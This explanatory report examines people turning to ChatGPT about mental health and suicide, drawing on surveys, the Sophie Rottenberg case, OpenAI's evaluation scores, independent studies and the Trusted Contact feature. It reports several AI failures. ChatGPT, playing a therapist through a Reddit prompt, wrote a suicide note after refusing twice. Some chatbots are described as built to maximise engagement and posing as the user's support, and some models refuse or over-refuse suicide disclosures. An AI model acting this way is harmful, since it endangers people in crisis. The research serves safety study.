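The usual explanation for why people turn to ChatGPT is that they can't get a therapist, and for many that is true. McBain, Bozick and colleagues cite government figures showing that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in a year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. Powell (2026) reports in *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* that Hao Yu, a co-author of both RAND studies, thinks chatbots could help make up for the shortage of clinicians if their advice is sound.

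Three groups in particular seem to turn to AI because care is hard to get.

- **People without insurance.** In KFF's poll, 40% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their physical or mental health, compared with 31% of insured adults, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*.
- **Young and lower-income adults.** About one in five people who used AI for health information told KFF that cost or access was a major reason, and the share was higher in these groups.
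- **Black Americans.** Gore (2026), in *WIB Report*, attributes their use of AI for mental health to gaps in access to care, and adds that many fear racial bias in the technology. In the Ueda survey, the odds of weekly use were twice as high for Black respondents as for white ones, even after adjusting for income and symptoms.

But the shares of insured and uninsured people who ask AI about their health differ by only nine percentage points, and most American adults have insurance, so most of those who ask must be insured. Ueda and colleagues found no clear pattern by income. People with no close friend to confide in were no more likely to use AI for support.

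People who have mental health care, or once had it, use chatbots more than people who never had it. Of the 638 weekly users in the Ueda survey, 172 were seeing a mental health professional, 339 had seen one in the past and 127 never had. After adjustment for symptoms and background, the odds of weekly use were about twice as high for people with experience of counselling as for people without it. In RAND's second survey, 27.7% of young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with about 17% of everyone else.

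In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, over three-quarters said patients had talked about using AI for support, diagnosis, conversation or companionship. More than a third had patients who used it as an *additional* mental health professional, according to HMP Global's *APA Survey Finds Patients Are Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026). Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, found that 245 of 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German university clinic (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The study included only people who had come to the clinic, so it could not count anyone who used a chatbot instead.

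The simplest explanation is that distress leads people to seek help from both therapists and chatbots. This fits the results of a study described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe distress.

Some people hope that chatbots will reach men, who seek help less often than women, but the evidence is mixed. In a British poll for Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, 42% of men and 33% of women had used chatbots for support. Women and girls had about twice the odds of using them for support in both the German clinic and RAND's second survey, while Ueda and colleagues found no difference.

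### Whether chatbot users see therapists less

Ueda and colleagues came closest to asking about replacement. They asked the 511 weekly users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they had done so less often, more often or equally often since they began using AI.

| Weekly AI users who had ever seen a professional | Number | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
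| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| In counselling now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In counselling only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Had suicidal thoughts in the past year | 120 | 30.0% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Twice as many people reported seeing a professional less often as reported seeing one more often, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT replaced therapy. Of the 145 people who answered "less", 118 were no longer in counselling. A woman who finished therapy because she felt better, and then started asking ChatGPT about her sleep, would answer "less", as would a father who quit to save money. The survey doesn't distinguish between these cases. Among people still in counselling, more had increased their visits than had cut them.

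The most worrying group is heavy users, who used AI for mental health every day or in long sessions on several days a week. Half of them saw professionals less than before. People with suicidal thoughts were no more likely than others to use AI weekly, but their odds of being heavy users were 2.4 times as high. However, this part of the survey included only 83 heavy users. Heavy use could also be either a cause or a result of seeing professionals less, since someone who has lost a therapist has more reason to spend hours with a chatbot.

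The finding that 30% of people with suicidal thoughts saw professionals less comes from 36 Americans who had all seen a professional at some point and who used AI for their mental health every week. Many of the 1.2 million people OpenAI counted live in countries with few therapists, and some mentioned suicide to ChatGPT only once, so it would be a mistake to apply the 30% to them.

KFF found that only 42% of people followed up with a mental health professional after consulting AI. This is even weaker evidence, because many questions about mental health don't require a professional, and some people who asked had no one to follow up with.

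### Where people would take suicidal thoughts

Most of these surveys are about mental health in general, but *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with clinically significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to seek help for suicidal thoughts from different sources. Participants reported their intentions, whether or not they had ever told a chatbot anything.

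Chatbots ranked below friends and family and below professionals. Ueda and colleagues also found a preference for professionals over AI in a much larger sample. They asked about half of their 1,805 respondents to imagine having suicidal thoughts, and those respondents rated getting help from a professional two points higher than getting it from AI on a seven-point scale. Even heavy AI users preferred a professional in that situation, although they rated the two about equally for other mental health concerns.

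Heo and colleagues then looked at whether people's intentions to seek help from a chatbot correlated with their intentions to seek it elsewhere. The correlation should be negative if chatbots replace people, and positive if some people simply seek help everywhere. They found no correlation with intentions to turn to friends and family, or to professionals as a group. Intentions to use chatbots correlated positively with intentions to use anonymous online sources, such as forums, so a chatbot may be a substitute for a forum for some people.

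After adjusting for people's general tendency to seek help, those more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to tell friends, which hints at replacement, but more inclined to tell a partner. With 58 people and many comparisons, either result could be due to chance. The lack of an overall correlation is also weak evidence, because in a sample this small a correlation below about 0.18 on the measure used would not be statistically significant.

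Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, asked people who use chatbots for emotional support why they do so. All 202 American adults in their November 2026 study had had a recent mental health problem, and about half had thought of suicide in the past year. Of the 202, 71.3% were seeing a therapist, taking psychiatric medication or doing both. Only 15.3% had gone the whole past year without help from a professional.

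The study's entry rules favoured people in care. People could qualify by having a condition that a professional had diagnosed, and nearly 95% of participants had received a diagnosis at some point in their lives. So the 71.3% figure is not an estimate of the share of all chatbot users, or of the million people in OpenAI's estimate, who have a therapist or a prescription.

| Reason for turning to AI instead of a person | Share who chose it |
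|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry someone | 62.4% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

Participants could choose several reasons, but when they had to name the most important one, 49.0% gave a reason to do with other people, such as being a burden or being judged, and 18.8% gave cost or availability. One woman was afraid to tell a professional because a hospital might admit her, leaving nobody to look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease.

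People might use ChatGPT in place of someone other than a therapist. A person who doesn't want to worry her sister might confide in ChatGPT instead and still see her therapist every week.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025, at 29. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the nearly 1,800 pages of conversation Rottenberg had with ChatGPT in her last months.

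She had far more support than most people in her position. She had left a job as a health policy analyst in Washington the year before, travelled, and moved in with her parents in the fall of 2024 when her mental health got worse. Her father, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychologist at Cornell University who studies depression and has had it. He helped her find a therapist, and both parents put her in touch with doctors about some physical problems. They knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. Nobody knew she was thinking of suicide. She had not told her parents, her best friend or her therapist.

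She had told ChatGPT, which she used mostly as an assistant for recipes, cover letters and names for a new puppy. But she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it play a therapist called Harry. When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, it praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan, which included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and calling 988, the American crisis line. It refused twice to write a suicide note for her, then wrote one the third time she asked. Her best friend found the conversations on her laptop months after she died.

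Lack of access doesn't explain this, and Rottenberg hadn't replaced her therapist with a chatbot either. In a survey that winter, she could have truthfully answered that she was in therapy and had supportive parents. A researcher would have counted her as using ChatGPT alongside human care, even though she relied on ChatGPT alone when it came to suicide.

NPR showed the conversations to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs Now Matters Now, a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts. She said the chatbot responded to what Rottenberg asked for and not necessarily to the state she was in. A therapist who knew about the suicidal thoughts would have started by asking when the first one came that day and what had happened just before it, because the answers help to show what sets the thoughts off. Whiteside would also have asked why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist, told her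 how many people in the same situation had found someone to trust, and helped her work out what to say.

Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human who is trained to assess the risk and can get them into care. Reiley, who is not a clinician, similarly said that the chatbot never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide and never challenged the harsh things her daughter wrote about herself.

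These are fair criticisms, but they compare ChatGPT with a therapist who knows that the patient is suicidal. Rottenberg's therapist didn't know, so never had the chance to intervene.

Newer chatbots still often urge users to seek outside help without asking what stands in the way. In the September 2026 tests by Nepal and colleagues, only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek such help, or 2.0%, asked that question.

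In a statement about Rottenberg's death, OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that ChatGPT is "not a substitute for professional mental health care" and that the company's safeguards are meant to guide people towards help in the real world. People may use ChatGPT differently from how OpenAI intends, and in this case it had introduced itself to Rottenberg as "your personal therapist".

### Would she have told someone else?

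Reiley thinks ChatGPT kept her daughter from confiding in people. She told NPR that without it "there would likely have been more spillover into her relationships with real people", and her daughter might still be alive.

Keeping suicidal thoughts secret is hard, and the strain can push a person to tell someone. If typing them to a chatbot brings some relief, the person may feel less need to tell anyone else. The chatbot may also encourage people to stay. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association, told NPR that companies design general chatbots to keep users engaged for as long as possible. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest also presented themselves most often as the user's support. In the study by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbots acted like a therapist, or prompted them to keep talking,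 relied more on AI in place of human support. Those correlations were modest, at 0.30 and 0.19, and people who want a replacement may well ask for that behaviour, as Rottenberg did with her prompt.

But Rottenberg might have told nobody even without ChatGPT. Reiley says her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart after so much success. The 2003 study of patients who died by suicide showed that people hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed. In the Ueda survey, 13.1% of adults said they usually turn to no one when they have mental health concerns. If Rottenberg was going to stay silent anyway, ChatGPT's advice to call 988 and talk to a professional was advice she would not otherwise have received.

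Speaking of Suicide (2025), a suicide prevention website, argued while discussing Rottenberg's death that some people can't share their darkest thoughts with another person, or feel they can't, and would lose something important if they could no longer tell a chatbot in private. The site's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes the idea of millions of people turning to AI about suicide as horrifying in some ways and also a source of hope.

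The stated preferences of people at risk give this view some support. Varadarajan and colleagues had participants rank six possible replies to a message about suicide, and scored how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation. The average was +1.30 among people with no recent suicidal thoughts and +0.54 among those with some. People with two or more signs of risk were about evenly split, with an average of +0.07.

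Both can happen at once, to different people. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical people with suicidal plans, 300 of whom would tell another person if there were no chatbots.

| | Chatbot reaches only people who would have stayed silent | Chatbot also absorbs half of the disclosures to people |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the chatbot only | 500 | 500 |
| Tell a person | 300 | 150 |
| Tell no one | 200 | 350 |

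OpenAI's count would be 500 in both columns. In the left column, nobody has talked to the chatbot instead of a person. In the right column, 150 people have told the chatbot instead of a friend, a parent or a therapist, but the other 350 have told it what they would otherwise have told no one.

Rottenberg's case can't show which column is closer to the truth. Reiley knew her daughter very well but hadn't known she was suicidal, so it is hard for anyone to say what her daughter would otherwise have disclosed. The surveys slightly support the view that most people add chatbots to whatever help they already have, while a minority, perhaps concentrated among heavy users, drift away from professionals. They offer very little evidence about what people would have told their friends and families.

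### A study that could tell

The easiest improvement would be for surveys to ask people whether their therapist knows about their suicidal thoughts, and whether anyone else does. Asking only whether they have a therapist misses cases like Rottenberg's.

Researchers would need an experiment to learn what people would have done without a chatbot, since even a good survey can't show that. They could recruit adults who have recently thought of suicide and who use chatbots for support, make sure that all of them have a human to call in a crisis, and ask a randomly chosen half not to discuss emotional matters with chatbots for two months. Each week, everyone would report whether they had told another person about any suicidal thoughts. If more people in the group without chatbots confided in someone, chatbots had been replacing some of these conversations. Equal numbers in both groups would mean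 chatbots had mostly been reaching people who would have told nobody.

The experiment would have to be large. If 30% of one group told someone and 25% of the other did, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 2,500, is more than 40 times as many people as Heo and colleagues had. Some participants would also go back to their chatbots, which would make any effect look smaller than it is.

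It would also have to record what people do. Experiments with imagined situations are easier to run. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* is a randomized experiment of this kind on professional help-seeking. But Nepal and colleagues point out that past programmes to encourage people to seek help improved their attitudes without, on average, getting more of them to do so.

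OpenAI could run a different experiment without asking anyone to give up ChatGPT. Half of the users who mention suicide would get the usual referral. The other half would also get a question about what makes it hard to tell someone, and an offer to help write the first message to a friend or therapist. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used chatbots in a crisis, argues for designing chatbots as this kind of bridge to human help. There is a little evidence that the wording matters. Nearly nine in ten of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but seeing one do so had no detectable link with contacting a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The experiment would show whether ChatGPT can get people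 to reach out to others, but not whether having ChatGPT available had kept them from doing so.

Researchers could also run a rougher test by checking whether more people than usual contact the 988 crisis line when ChatGPT stops working for a few hours. A clear rise would suggest that some people use ChatGPT instead of a crisis line. If contacts didn't rise, that would prove little, because people could wait or open another chatbot, and because ChatGPT might replace other conversations, such as those with family, that nobody records hourly.

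## How well ChatGPT answers people who mention suicide

A harmful answer to someone who mentions suicide encourages it, agrees that nothing can get better, or helps the person prepare. Other answers are safe but unhelpful, such as a crisis number followed by an abrupt change of subject. The same person can get both good and harmful answers, as Sophie Rottenberg did.

In November 2025 the BBC reported that ChatGPT had given harmful answers to Viktoria, a young Ukrainian woman living in Poland, when she wrote to it about suicide. She did not act on the answers and later got medical help. OpenAI called the messages heartbreaking and said they involved an earlier version of ChatGPT.

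### OpenAI's results from October 2025

The post that contained the 0.15% estimate also contained OpenAI's test results for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| Result | What OpenAI compared | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 91% of answers complied with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, up from 77% | October and August versions of GPT-5, scored by software | More than 1,000 difficult test conversations |
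| 52% fewer undesired answers | October version of GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Difficult test conversations (n=630) |
| An estimated 65% fewer answers that fell short | ChatGPT before and after the update | Real conversations |
| More than 95% reliability | No comparison figure | Long test conversations chosen because failure was likely |

In the first test, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. This 61% drop is close to the 65% drop OpenAI estimated for real conversations.

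The system card addendum that OpenAI published the same day (a system card is a company's report on a model's safety tests) used a less strict standard. An answer passed if it contained nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid, so a useless answer could pass. The October version scored 93.3% in the category for self-harm intent, up from 87.4%. It scored 89.0% in the category for self-harm instructions, up from 80.5%, which means about one answer in nine in that category still failed.

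OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which tends to exaggerate a new model's improvement. If two equally good models each answered 100 out of 10,000 conversations badly, and 40 of those conversations were the same, a test made up of the old model's 100 failures would give the old model 0% and the new one 60%. OpenAI's test can't have been that skewed, since the August version passed 77% of it, but some of the improvement may come from how the company picked the cases.

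The clinicians' comparison has the advantage of human judges, but they agreed only about three-quarters of the time. The 65% estimate is the most relevant to users because it describes real conversations. But it reflects both the new model and other safeguards OpenAI introduced, so it doesn't show how much the model improved.

OpenAI also didn't say what share of answers fell short before the update. A 65% reduction could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Ten times as many answers would still fall short in the first case.

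### Why 9% of 1.2 million is the wrong calculation

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The 9% failure rate therefore can't be used to calculate how many of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate get a bad answer each week.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, explains how hard such tests are. The conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI includes bad replies from older models in them, so the new model has to respond well after the conversation has already gone wrong. This is much harder than responding to someone who opens a new chat with one sentence about wanting to die.

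As an example with invented rates, if 2% of real conversations were as hard as those in the test, and ChatGPT failed in 9% of the hard ones and 0.5% of the rest, its overall failure rate would be 0.67%. That would be about 8,000 people a week if each person had one conversation a week. The failure rate in hard conversations can therefore be much higher than the overall rate.

Multiplying 9% by the number of people also treats each person as if they got only one answer. OpenAI's message figure is consistent with up to about eight messages about suicide per person per week. If 1% of answers fell short at random, someone who got eight answers would have a 7.7% chance of getting at least one bad one. Among 1.2 million such people, about 93,000 would get at least one. So 108,000 isn't a safe upper limit either, and it has no reliable connection to the real number.

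The 9% includes any answer that did not fully comply with what OpenAI wanted, so even a correct count of failures would include both harmful and unhelpful answers.

In the GPT-5.1 addendum, OpenAI referred to the "extremely low prevalence" of undesired responses in sensitive situations, but didn't say what it was a share of. Bad replies to messages about suicide could be common among replies to those messages and still be a tiny share of all replies. For example, if such messages made up 0.05% of the total and 10% of the replies to them were bad, those bad replies would be only one in 20,000 of all replies.

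### An estimate of bad answers across all chatbots

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used OpenAI's disclosure for a more ambitious calculation. They wanted to know how many conversations a year there are in which an American seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. Their method had four steps:

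1. They estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, starting from ChatGPT's user counts. They assumed that 18% of its users were American and scaled up according to ChatGPT's share of web traffic. The result grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
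3. They derived the share of bad answers from OpenAI's results on difficult conversations: about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. They multiplied the two month by month.

The totals were about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that both could be off by roughly a factor of two, so the range is 1.2 to 4.8 million for 2024 and 2 to 8 million for 2025.

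The first two steps assume that people who use other chatbots are as likely to write about suicide as people who use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's October 2025 percentage also held in early 2024. Both are guesses, though not unreasonable ones.

The main problem is the third step, which applies failure rates from hard tests to ordinary conversations, as the 108,000 calculation also does. If the failure rates in ordinary conversations were a tenth of the test rates, the total for 2025 would be 400,000, well outside the stated range.

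The rates also fit poorly with OpenAI's other evidence. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but the clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October version of GPT-5 found a 52% reduction. If chatbot use grew steadily during 2025, about four-fifths of that year's 4 million bad conversations come from January to July, when the assumed failure rate was 60%. The total therefore depends mostly on how GPT-4o did in difficult tests.

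Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals, because a constant bias cancels out. They estimate that relevant conversations tripled while bad ones grew by a factor of 1.7, so the risk per conversation fell by almost half. They gave a 58.6% probability to this pattern of wider use and lower risk, and 31.6% to a trend too unclear to classify. A fall is plausible, since every comparison in OpenAI's October post also suggests one, but its size is doubtful because tests built from old models' failures exaggerate improvement.

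Mengesha and colleagues also searched two public databases of AI incidents, which compile news reports. After they removed duplicates and reports that grouped many cases together, one database contained one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025. The other seemed to show an increase from two harmful conversations in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That statement describes what users write, but the software the researchers used to read the database had counted it as evidence of how chatbots answer.

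### How newer models score

OpenAI now tests answers in two ways. The standard test checks the last reply in a difficult conversation. In the other, software plays the user in a long exchange, and the score is the share of the chatbot's replies that stay within policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, published on 6 August 2026, reports self-harm scores from both tests for six versions of its models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT that day.

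| Model | Standard test | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 93.2% | 91.1% |

The June update was a big improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost some of it. The share of replies that broke policy in simulated conversations tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI acknowledged that the increase was statistically significant. The company released the model anyway and said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the model on real users.

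That is less reassuring than it sounds, because bad answers to people in crisis are hard to count in a limited trial. In a trial with a million users per model, each group would contain about 1,500 people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the old model gave one in 200 of them a bad answer, seven or eight people would be affected. A new model that gave bad answers twice as often would affect about 15, and chance could explain the difference. OpenAI had warned in November 2025 that such measurements have "wide error bars".

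OpenAI got these scores by testing the models without the additional safeguards in the ChatGPT app, and it again chose difficult cases. On separate tests with stricter standards for users under 18, Sol scored 98.7% for self-harm and Luna scored 97.7%.

OpenAI says it revises its policies, datasets and grading software, so scores from different documents can't be reliably compared. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from early May, gave that model 87.8% on the standard test and 91.3% in simulated conversations. By August, OpenAI's scores for the original GPT-5.5 Instant had fallen to 84.4% and 83.9%. The score for GPT-5.1 Instant fell further, from 92.5% in results OpenAI published in December 2025 to 83.6% in the May card. The October 2025 score of 93.3% for self-harm intent and the August 2026 score of 93.4% therefore don't show that ChatGPT's performance stayed the same.

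Newer models don't always score higher than older ones in the same document. In the May card, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 97.6% in simulated conversations about self-harm, while its successor GPT-5.3 Instant scored 92.4% and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a harder test, in which no single message reveals the user's intent and the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. OpenAI reported significant gains over its earlier models on these conversations, which covered self-harm and violence. It also reported that across all its safety evaluations, GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or lecture the user. If these results carry over to ordinary use, users should get fewer harmful or unhelpful answers.

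### What independent researchers found

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's real conversations as OpenAI can, so they write their own or use posts from social media. Many of their findings concern answers that are safe but unhelpful.

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so its percentages do not apply to ChatGPT. In the study, 43 American therapists and trainees played five invented clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The participants put each statement into their own words and then assessed the model's reply. They assessed 829 replies in all.

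Nearly every reply expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. But only 41% named a specific resource such as a crisis line, and 14% invited the client to keep talking about the problem. These invitations became rarer as the client disclosed more, and after seven messages the model was 16% as likely to offer one as at the start. Judd and colleagues worry that a person who has just opened up may feel dismissed and stop looking for help.

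The chatbots in the refusal tests by Nepal and colleagues had almost the opposite problem. Nearly all their first referrals named a specific resource, and most chatbots kept talking after the user refused a referral, but many stopped mentioning anyone else who could help. Each chatbot went through 150 scripted conversations, in which the user began by expressing a wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts or an intention to act. After refusing referrals, the user changed the subject to medieval history to test whether the chatbot would bring up outside help again on its own.

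The study included five models from OpenAI, one of which was the model then serving ChatGPT's free users.

| OpenAI model | Still recommended outside help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about safety | Replies about medieval history that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 38.2% |
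| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 53.9% |
| ChatGPT's default model for free users | 0.0% | 98.4% | 1.6% |

The last row, for the default model, matters most because the great majority of ChatGPT's users don't pay. While the conversation was still about suicide, the model nearly always asked whether the user was safe, and it offered to keep talking in every reply, but it never persisted through all ten refusals. When the user changed the subject to castles, it almost always did too, although it brought up outside help again at some point in 34% of conversations.

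None of this is harmful in the way that Viktoria's answers were. It isn't obvious how often a chatbot should repeat itself, and Nepal and colleagues leave the question open. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through nearly every refusal but asked about safety in only 2.0% of those replies, which could feel like talking to a recorded message. Nepal and colleagues did find that the user's level of danger made more difference to whether the chatbots returned to the subject. After the change of topic, 68.4% of users who had stated an intention to die got another referral, compared with 40.0% of those who had only wished to be dead.

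The researchers used a script that gave every chatbot identically worded refusals, while a real person might soften or explain a refusal. They also reached the models through a service for software developers, without any instructions or safeguards that the ChatGPT app adds.

Such instructions can make a large difference. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models replied to more than 3,200 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two were older or open models from OpenAI, but none was the current ChatGPT. Another language model checked each reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring the person's distress, giving false information or agreeing with harmful beliefs.

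Without special instructions, only three models refused to engage more than occasionally. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused most often, in 21% to 28% of its replies, depending on the set of posts. Faults were much more common than refusals. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 17.8% to 63.9% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model. The most common was too little attention to what the person wrote.

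The researchers then gave the models a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging the disclosure, checking whether the person was safe and helping them find support. Combined with labels describing each post, the protocol cut the share of faulty replies to Reddit posts to between 1.9% and 3.3%. Labels alone did not help. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini got labels for the themes in a post but no advice on how to respond, its share of faulty replies rose from 39.4% to 56.7%.

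Goel and colleagues also looked inside some of the models to find out why they refuse. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists separately for ordinary harmful requests and harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a pattern linked to refusal. Although they had left suicide out of the examples, the pattern predicted which disclosures of suicidal thoughts two of the models would refuse. This suggests, but does not prove, that a model can react to such a disclosure partly as if it were a dangerous request.

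Suppressing the pattern nearly eliminated refusals in one of these models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. But on a set of Reddit posts chosen to include many that drew refusals, the share of its replies that had a fault rose from 48.2% to 71.9%. Forcing a model to engage can therefore replace an unhelpful refusal with a worse answer. The clinicians' protocol reduced both refusals and faults. However, a language model graded the replies, and each test covered a single reply to a post written for other people, so the protocol may work less well in a long conversation.

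### What the lawsuits allege

After the Raine family sued in August 2025, other families and users brought cases over ChatGPT and mental health. Mengesha and colleagues write that the wrongful death suits against chatbot companies allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems. Both claims are allegations, and the second is much harder to prove than the wording of a chat because it concerns cause.

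On 27 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that a court had coordinated some of these cases into a single proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. The court had not yet assigned a judge. Coordinating the cases does not decide whether their claims are true. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, arguing that initial filings often leave out important circumstances. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but a complaint does include only the messages one side selected, from what may be thousands.

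The lawsuits could still produce better evidence about ChatGPT's answers than OpenAI has published. Plaintiffs can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, which might include the failure rate from before the October 2025 update.

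## How few of these conversations can lead to a Trusted Contact alert

A suicidal person who gets a good answer from ChatGPT is still alone with a chatbot. OpenAI designed Trusted Contact to bring in someone who knows them. Suppose the woman with the lease had named her sister as her contact in the spring. After she wrote that she had chosen a day, ChatGPT would tell her that it might notify her sister. If OpenAI's reviewers then read the conversation and were worried, her sister would get a short message asking her to check in.

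Most of the people in OpenAI's estimate probably drop out long before that point, because they never named anyone.

### From signing up to the alert

Only adults can sign up for Trusted Contact (18 and over in most countries, 19 and over in South Korea), and only with a personal account. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature is not available in the shared workspaces that companies and universities use.

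The user chooses one person, who doesn't need a ChatGPT account but must accept the invitation within a week. If that person declines or overlooks the email, no alert can go out until the user finds someone else. Contacts can also remove themselves later, which can take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*.

OpenAI's software then has to detect a serious concern, and it may miss someone who uses slang or a private code. The feature also doesn't cover voice chats, but OpenAI said it was working on adding them, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

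If the software detects a concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A user who doesn't see this message can be sure that no reviewer will read the conversation to decide whether to alert the contact, and that no alert will be sent. A user who does see it can reach out first, or try to prevent the alert by removing the contact. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI's help page doesn't explain whether doing so during a review stops the alert.

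Trained staff then decide whether to send the alert, which goes out by email, text message, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. The contact learns only that the person discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. The alert includes no chat details, so the sister would not learn that the woman had named a day. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask plainly about suicide and, if they get no reply, to try reaching the person another way or contact another trusted person. But a contact who is asleep or on a plane may not see the alert for hours, and OpenAI warns users not to rely on the feature alone.

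The table starts with the 1.35 million people a week that NPR calculated from OpenAI's percentage. All the rates in the table are invented because OpenAI has not published any of them.

| Stage | Share who get this far from the stage before | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | | 1,350,000 |
| Have invited a contact | 2% | 27,000 |
| Have a contact who accepted | 50% | 13,500 |
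| Trigger the software and see ChatGPT's message | 50% | 6,750 |
| Have an alert sent by reviewers | 50% | 3,375 |

At these rates, an alert would be sent for one person in 400. Even if the software were perfect and reviewers approved every case, that would rise only to one in 100, because just 1% of people have a contact who accepted. If ten times as many people signed up and the other rates stayed the same, it would be one in 40.

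### The alert has its own threshold

For simplicity, the table counts everyone whose conversations lead to an alert among the 1.35 million, but OpenAI uses different tests for the two groups. Explicit signs of planning or intent are enough for a user to be counted in the 0.15%, while an alert requires a "serious safety concern", which OpenAI has not defined in any detail.

A man might write that he decided last night to end his life, but that he has since told his brother and they are now in a hospital waiting room. He could count towards the 0.15% because he stated his intention explicitly, but a reviewer might see no need for an alert. The woman who never named a day, and only hinted at her plans in two separate chats, would fall outside the 0.15%, though a reviewer might be more worried about her than about him.

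OpenAI has also described what the alerts cover in two ways. Its launch post in May referred to users talking about harming themselves, while the help page refers to suicide. The difference may only be tidier wording, but if the policy has changed, someone who injures themselves without wanting to die may no longer be covered.

The number of Trusted Contact alerts, if OpenAI ever published it, could not confirm or refute the 0.15% estimate. A low number might mean that few people had signed up, that the threshold for an alert was high or that the software missed cases.

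### How many cases reviewers could handle

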